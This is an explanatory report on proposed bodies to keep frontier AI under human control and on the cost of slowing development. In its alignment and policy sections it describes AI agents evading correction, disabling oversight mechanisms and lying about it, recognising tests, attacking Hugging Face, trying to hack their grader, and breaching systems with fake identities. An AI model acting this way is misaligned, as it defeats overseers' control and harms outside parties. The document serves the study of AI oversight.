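# An oversight body to keep advanced AI under human control, and the price of slower progress

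## What would an AI alignment body be, and what is it for?

An AI alignment body is an organisation whose job is to keep advanced artificial intelligence under human control. It could be anything from a laboratory that studies how to make AI systems behave as their makers intend to an international agency that can order a data centre to stop work. Proposals for such bodies differ most over the power to slow AI development when safety work has fallen behind. Using that power would also delay any benefits the technology brings, and much of the debate is about whether the added safety is worth the delay.

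The proposals concern the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, known as frontier AI, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than writing the model's rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments commissioned, describes how this works. Developers collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data, then run it through the network on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This process, called pre-training,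 produces a base model with broad knowledge.

In post-training, developers refine that model by training it on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produces high-scoring outputs. The scores can come from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then add filters and tools and release the system as a service or as weights that anyone can download.

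Compute means the chips and data centres used for AI, and also the amount of calculation they perform. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the compute for one frontier training run cost about $500 million, and they expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Few organisations can pay that, and inspectors can visit large data centres, so many oversight plans start with compute. It is an imperfect means of control because a developer can spread a training run over several sites, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a cheap technique called distillation that passes on much of the larger model's ability.

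Release comes late in this sequence. Companies also use models internally, including for their own research, and outsiders know little about that use. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this internal use.

### Alignment, and how control could fail

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train systems by rewarding behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour.

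Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment that illustrates this. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still navigated competently, but it went past the coin to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from even a perfect training record which of the two the agent had learned.

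In a game this is harmless. But a company might give a far more capable agent a subtly wrong goal and access to the company's computer systems. If staff noticed and tried to correct the agent, the correction would stop it from reaching its goal, so an agent that plans well towards that goal may produce plans that avoid correction, for instance by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for this to happen: the system is capable enough, it tends to use that capability against oversight, and its deployment gives it the access it needs. They also describe a slower route, in which people hand over so many decisions that they oversee the system in name only.

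Alignment and control are therefore different. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A fully aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too if the safeguards around it hold. An alignment body could work on either alignment or control.

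In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues cite, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 such studies, covering eight properties that a dangerous system would probably need, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating grades the evidence and is not a direct measure of probability. Most of the findings point towards the risk, but they come from artificial settings, and no study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues also note that strong evidence for the most dangerous properties may be unobtainable, because no responsible researcher would run the realistic test, so an oversight body that must wait for proof could wait indefinitely.

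### Systems that build their successors

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks. That reason has weakened quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. The February survey put this length at just over two hours for software work, doubling about every seven months. In November, METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

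Task length grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, but tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, it grows 32-fold in eighteen months, which is a short time for drafting a regulation.

The trend has held up better than the exact task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google report internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the figure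 OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. Progress also lags on work that calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came close. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes progress on well-defined tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. AI research includes a lot of such work, but also a lot that is less well defined or harder to check.

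That matters because of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build their own, more capable successors. It has not happened in full, but AI already does part of the work. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems. People worry that the process could lead to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms the best human experts at almost every mental task.

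Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop with three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields better models. If the loop is strong enough, each round comes faster than the last even with no additional chips. The second step is the most likely to fail, because researchers must run experiments and experiments need compute, which extra labour does not supply. Davidson takes the roughly twofold speed-up so far as evidence against the strictest version of that objection, but still thinks the matter "could go either way". Even without a runaway loop, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations describes a much more extreme scenario, in which innovation times shrink from months to seconds.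 That is hard to reconcile with pre-training runs that occupy huge numbers of chips for weeks.

Even the moderate version shortens the time for correction. Developers find many faults by testing a model and watching people use it, then fix them in the next version. If that version arrives three times as quickly, they have only a third as long to find faults. And if the faulty model helped write its successor's training code and tests, the successor may have the same fault.

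### Five kinds of body

The simplest alignment body does research. It might study how to interpret a model's internal workings, or how to use one AI system to supervise another, and publish what it finds. It could not order developers to do anything, so its influence would depend on whether they chose to adopt its methods.

A testing body examines models and reports on them. If the law gives it a right of access, it could order a developer to hand over a model and the relevant records, but it could not forbid a release. Without that right, it works on whatever terms the developer accepts. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had unusually deep access to the company and published their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic held the right to remove non-public information and used it on most of the evidence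 METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the details could help other AI developers, is reasonable, but outsiders still cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. Testers also face a technical problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it once was.

A national regulator that issues licences could order a developer to submit safety evidence before a large training run, keep the estimated chance of catastrophe below a legal limit, fix a fault, withdraw a model or stop training. If only release needs a licence, a company could still build a dangerous system and run it internally. The regulator's orders also apply only within its country's jurisdiction.

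An international inspectorate exists to solve that last problem. Its work is verification, which means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it rather than trusting them to do so. It could require a developer to declare its data centres, admit inspectors and keep records of training runs. The treaty would determine whether it could also order a run to stop. Governments might well keep that decision for themselves and act on the inspectors' findings.

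In a joint international development project, several governments would pool money, staff and compute to build frontier AI themselves. The project's managers would set the pace directly, as a company's managers do now. Unless the member governments also banned frontier work elsewhere, the project would have no authority over outside developers and would simply compete with them.

These types can be combined, and they suit different views of what the problem is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recommended safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI to counter a race between developers in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), so they evidently thought research and testing would not be enough.

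### What delay costs and what it buys

A body that can issue binding orders could use that power either to pace AI development or to pause it. Pacing means making frontier capabilities grow more slowly than developers would choose. A pause is a temporary stop, with stated conditions for starting and ending it.

Either way, benefits arrive later. AI systems already help in healthcare, scientific research and education, and a treatment delayed by two years comes too late for some patients. Delay also carries a strategic risk if only some developers slow down, because the others gain on them and a less careful company or government may take the lead.

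Slower progress gives researchers time to find out how to align more capable systems, and gives institutions time to prepare for them. The main argument for accepting delay is that a society can speed up again if it has waited too long, but may not get a second attempt if it loses control of a superintelligent system. That is a good reason to accept some delay, but how much depends on how far each extra month lowers the danger, and a month without useful safety work may lower it hardly at all. Governments that act before they understand a problem can also lock in rules that do not work, a risk that Bengio and colleagues describe as part of an "evidence dilemma".

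### Why developers might not slow down alone

Competition makes it difficult for AI companies to slow down, even if the people who run them fear losing control. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race, and give each outcome an invented score. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because the danger is greater. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races). So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the real situation similarly, as pressure to deploy unsafe systems although doing so is in nobody's interest.

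A company that races alone may still lose control of what it builds, so perhaps racing alone is worth only 2. Each developer then does best to slow down if the other does, but needs assurance that the other will. Anthropic has described its own position this way. In a June 2026 passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if there were systems to verify that others had done the same. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was skeptical, telling Scientific American that he thought Anthropic's chief executive wanted to keep going at full speed, and that Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, would never slow down.

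The disagreement affects what kind of body could work. If developers are racing mainly because they can't be sure the others would slow down too, an inspectorate that reliably shows each of them what the others are doing might be enough. But if at least one leading developer would rather race ahead while the others slow down, inspection alone would not stop it, and governments would have to add penalties heavy enough to change its mind.

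## Who is asking for such a body, and who opposes it?

The first widely noticed demand for a slowdown came in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If developers refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose one. No leading developer stopped, and one signatory, Elon Musk, launched a new AI company, xAI, a few months later.

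That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues said they expected the world to need a permanent institution similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The new agency would inspect AI systems above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits of them and restrict their deployment. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he favoured the idea, and "an IAEA for AI" became the usual shorthand.

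### What the developers propose

In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The company offered to join in if its rivals verifiably did the same, but it attached further terms. Several well-funded developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Favaro and Clark name no organisation to do this, but it is hard to see how their terms could hold without one.

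They also say that Anthropic could stop on its own at once, but that the main effect would be to put another company in the lead. They concede that checking compliance would be difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and the inspection systems of earlier arms treaties took decades to build.

OpenAI came closer to asking for a body outright. Four days later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals should be to let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs to catch up. In the same plan, they made building an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals and said that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They want this because alignment is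 a hard research problem too, and they think people will need AI's help to solve it.

The two aims are compatible if the organisation is working before automated research takes off. But March 2028 was only 21 months away, and Altman and Pachocki did not say when the organisation would start, at what threshold it would act or who would run it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more specific, and his demands grew during the year. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed US regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release. He also wanted democracies to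 form a coalition that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and gradually draw in other countries.

By September, Amodei also wanted developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he wrote, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building AI. The second is an incident at OpenAI that alarmed him. During a test run, a group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that a more capable group, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, which in his own judgement could happen within six to twelve months.

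He favors delay because he believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The extra time has to come before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers have to spend it on alignment. He thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about the systems that worry him now. He also expects a coordinated slowdown to preserve both the companies' commercial positions and the US lead, which is a bigger assumption and depends on who takes part.

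Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to arrange among themselves, so governments would have to help.
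- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Two days after the essay, Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. By the end of the month, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) described technology companies as divided over slowing down for the sake of safety.

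Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes it at length. Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release. He also proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

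Anthropic adopted a shorter version at once. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and it put off pre-training its own next model by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled such measures and found that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. These are medians with wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about how AI research speeds up. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's measures so far will slow it only slightly.

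### What governments have said

The most official request is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed on 21 September. The signatories include the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. They want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

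The leaders committed only to exploring an institution that brings states together, which is much less than OpenAI or Amodei proposed. Such an institution could stop a training run only if those states acted. The word "mandatory" appears in a request to companies, which cannot bind one another.

Perspektif counted 26 countries behind the call by 25 September. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that neither the United States nor China had joined. This is the biggest difficulty because most frontier developers are in those two countries, so the signatories would have little direct authority over the companies that worry them.

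Two former officials had made a similar plea a few days before. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argued that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief. Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which sends inspectors to chemical plants and is roughly the kind of body that supporters of an AI inspectorate want.

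The UN was sympathetic. Aguirre reports in *Statement* (2026) that a UN-backed scientific panel warned on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and that Guterres called the next day for "responsible pacing". On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. Elizabeth Schulze and Michelle Stoddart report in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share the reports. He and Amodei both said they would slow down when safety required it. Altman added that a few companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

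The US government publicly opposes international regulation of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and intended to stay ahead, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. ABC News also reports that he calls fears about AI a "hoax". A year earlier his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The administration opposes oversight less consistently at home, and in June Amodei welcomed an executive order as an incremental step towards a larger government role.

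China was absent from the September call, but its stated position is more favourable to an international body than that suggests. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, the government said that AI must always remain under human control and supported UN discussions about an institution to govern the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. But the 2023 document also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and Amodei's coalition, which would deny chips to adversaries, chiefly China, is such a group. The Chinese government could therefore support an international body and still refuse the one that American developers are most likely to accept. Its general support for human control also doesn't show whether it would admit inspectors to its data centres.

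### Campaigners who want more

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September speeches but wanted every country to act without waiting for a treaty. He wants AI companies to need one licence before they develop a system and another before they release it. He also wants criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement. Countries would bar companies that could not comply from their markets. Market bans would give governments outside the United States some power over American developers, because a country does not need Washington's consent to close its own market. The bans would work only if a developer cared more about the lost sales than about being free to continue as before.

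Other campaigns target superintelligence itself. ControlAI, based in London, wants a ban on developing it. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Team Human campaigns for a global slowdown. The broader *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits on unacceptable uses and behaviour of AI. More than 300 prominent people back it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

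Such lists of names can suggest support for stronger measures than the signatories endorsed. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a ControlAI campaign, but the statement they supported called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is much milder than a ban.

Lifland accepts the same danger as Amodei but disagrees strongly with him. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an American slowdown alone cannot be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a deal like his group's *AI 2040: Plan A* or a draft agreement from the Machine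 Intelligence Research Institute. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Most of this disagreement comes from how hard each man thinks alignment is. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely if they make the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. The complaint is fair, though Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement.

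### The case against

Some opponents doubt the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new capability changes the world only as organisations adopt it. They say adoption takes decades and is slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, which gives society time to find and correct faults. They would rather help institutions withstand accidents and misuse than restrict who may build AI.

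The Hugging Face incident partly fits this view, since ordinary institutions absorbed it without serious harm. But the agents reached outside systems during a developer's own test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection.

Anthropic's own testing also casts some doubt on whether AI will soon build its successors unaided. The company tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research session better than its researchers. In 129 cases where the researcher had chosen badly, a second model that could see how the session ended preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 64% of the time. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude was therefore often useful for catching mistakes but far from able to replace a researcher with good judgement. Those results date from spring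 2026, and AI's abilities have risen quickly since. Favaro and Clark themselves say full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

Others accept the danger but doubt the proposed remedy. The commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations predicts AI that rewrites itself within seconds, but says the race cannot slow down and describes Anthropic's proposal as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". These skeptics usually fear that China would stay out of an agreement or cheat on it, and take the lead while others waited.

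Anthropic shares part of this fear, so its offer to slow down depends on verification. If China refused to allow checks, Anthropic would have no obligation to slow down, which removes much of the objection's force. The objection applies much more strongly to measures that one country takes alone, such as Amodei's waiting period. Those measures shorten the US lead, and how much of it the country can safely give up depends on how long it is. Trump and Lifland evidently have very different views of its length.

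Others distrust the companies' motives. razomua.media's *Claude Wrote 80% of Its Own Code* reports that critics noted Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares to the public, having just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company. Warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to build its own successor also advertises the product. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, read Anthropic's June post as a mixture of self-analysis, marketing and sincere conviction.

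The companies' conduct gives the critics some support. Both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the week or so after their September calls for pacing. The releases do not contradict Amodei's proposal, which never asked companies to stop releasing models, but they show that the calls had changed little by then. Anthropic's later delay and its promise to let evaluators in are better evidence of sincerity because they require the company to give something up, though not very much if Lifland is right. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the 14-day wait. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not seem to treat the measure as a serious sacrifice.

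Bad motives would be a reason to distrust rules that the leading companies write for themselves and to prefer a body that can check the companies' claims, but they would not make the proposal wrong.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, objects for a different reason: he worries about an imbalance of power. In a June post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he said that nobody should try to slow recursive self-improvement and that it should be as open and widely shared as possible. He offered a simple test for those who do want a slowdown: the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else may. He complained that Anthropic does the reverse.

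Howard claimed that under this rule the frontier would by definition stop advancing. That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and a third company could then use that one to build the next. The rule would still keep any one company from pulling far ahead, which is what he cares about most.

### What the public thinks

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, published a poll of US adults on 8 October 2026 in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans chose "too fast". As early as July 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% preferred slowing AI development down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The two results are not directly comparable, because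 one question was about how fast AI is developing and the other was about what people would prefer.

Neither poll measures support for an alignment body. People may answer "too fast" because they fear for their jobs, and still oppose a new regulator or an international inspectorate. Respondents to these questions also did not have to weigh a delay against getting medical treatments later or having a smaller lead over China, so their answers do not show how much delay voters would accept.

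The main positions differ in the power they would create and in who would hold it:

| Who | Power they want | Who would hold it | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Verify a slowdown or pause and settle disputes | Not specified | Developers at or near the frontier, in several countries |
| Altman and Pachocki of OpenAI | Coordinate a slowdown when safety work falls behind | An international organisation | The leading AI developers |
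| Amodei, by November 2026 | Test models, block training, internal use or release, and impose a waiting period | The US government, with licensed testers | Frontier AI companies |
| Leaders' call from the President of the Republic of Finland | Set standards, enable verification and convene states | A possible new international institution | Companies and UN member states |
| Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute | License development and release, halt recursive self-improvement, close markets | Each national government | AI companies that operate or sell there |
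| Lifland of the AI Futures Project | Pause AI research and development, then slow it by agreement | The US and Chinese governments | Frontier developers in both countries |
| ControlAI | Ban the development of superintelligence | Governments | All developers |
| Team Human | Slow development worldwide | Governments | All developers |
| US government | No international power over AI | National authorities only | Nobody outside national law |
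| Chinese government | Govern AI through the UN, without exclusive blocs | An international institution, powers unspecified | UN member states |
| Howard, in Willison | No power to slow AI, and wide access to the best models | Nobody | Nobody |

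## Which oversight bodies exist now, and can any of them stop a developer?

No AI oversight body operating in late 2026 has clear legal authority to make a frontier developer stop training a dangerous model or using it internally. The European Union comes closest, because it can force a company to take a model off the European market. Most other bodies can examine only what developers choose to show them.

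### The testing institutes and the UN panel

The best known government tester is the UK's AI Security Institute. The British government created it in November 2023 inside its science and technology department, building on a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Ministers set it up without legislation, so it relies on developers agreeing to show it unreleased models.

Testing under such agreements can still reveal serious problems. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions while the institute was testing them. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, and some kept up potentially harmful activity against real people. The institute disclosed this, but it had no legal power to keep either model off the market.

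The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed the original institute up to $10 million in 2024, about a fiftieth of the compute cost of one frontier training run two years later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to the centre for testing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements behind this testing as voluntary and focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a list that does not include loss of control.

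Nine countries and the EU have linked their institutes in an international network since November 2024. Its members include the United States, the UK, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. The members run joint tests and compare methods, which should make their results easier to trust. The network has no right of access to models, so its members can examine a model only if a developer has shown it to one of them.

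The UN's scientific panel on AI has even less access to the models. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 as a group of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research for governments once a year. Its mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. The panel can issue warnings, as it did in September, but it cannot ask a company for its records.

### The US executive order of June 2026

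On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the US government a formal way to examine frontier models before release, if the developer agrees. Federal agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). A participating developer would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

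The order is mainly about cyberattacks. It directs the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to act through bodies that include the National Security Agency, according to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026). These agencies know how to judge whether a model could help someone break into a bank or a power grid. Judging whether a model will pursue its developer's goals is a different problem, and a model that does well on a cybersecurity test could still do badly on this one. The 30 days also come just before release, so they don't cover earlier internal use.

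Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed signing because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives. The version he signed requires no licence, permit or clearance for a new model. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the change to concern about American competitiveness, the same reason Trump later gave the UN for opposing international rules.

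### Laws that bind developers

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and has reported having more than 125 staff. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

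Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and examine a model directly, including its source code. If that examination raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

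This is real power over sales in Europe, but it gives little control over development. The Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. If the Commission ordered a model's withdrawal, an American company could comply and still use the model in San Francisco to build its successor.

California and New York have also passed laws that bind frontier developers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Few laws anywhere cover internal use. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation,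 a small sum for a frontier developer. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and sets a shorter normal reporting deadline of 72 hours.

Neither state requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model. Federal politicians may also override their laws. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill, published around the time of the June order, that would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

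Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China can therefore keep a product off the Chinese market. But the rules mostly govern what chatbots tell people, and they exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. European law is also weakest on internal use.

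### Evaluators inside the companies

Private evaluators now have a closer view of that internal work than most governments do. In October 2026, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It says the company cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so Anthropic would prefer that trusted outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

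Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require the removal of certain sensitive material (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. According to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for significant control over publication during negotiations, although Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

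The first big test of the arrangement was METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This improved on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. But METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have judged it differently.

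Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused a week later, in order to keep the missing material from competitors, but acknowledged that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify (White 2026). Byrne replied the same day. He accepted that the company had reasons not to publish the material, but said they did not prevent it from showing the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December (Byrne 2026).

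For now, a legislature that wants to know how fast AI is improving itself depends on a private company's permission to find out.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors, whom it named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes, they are studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice.
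- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

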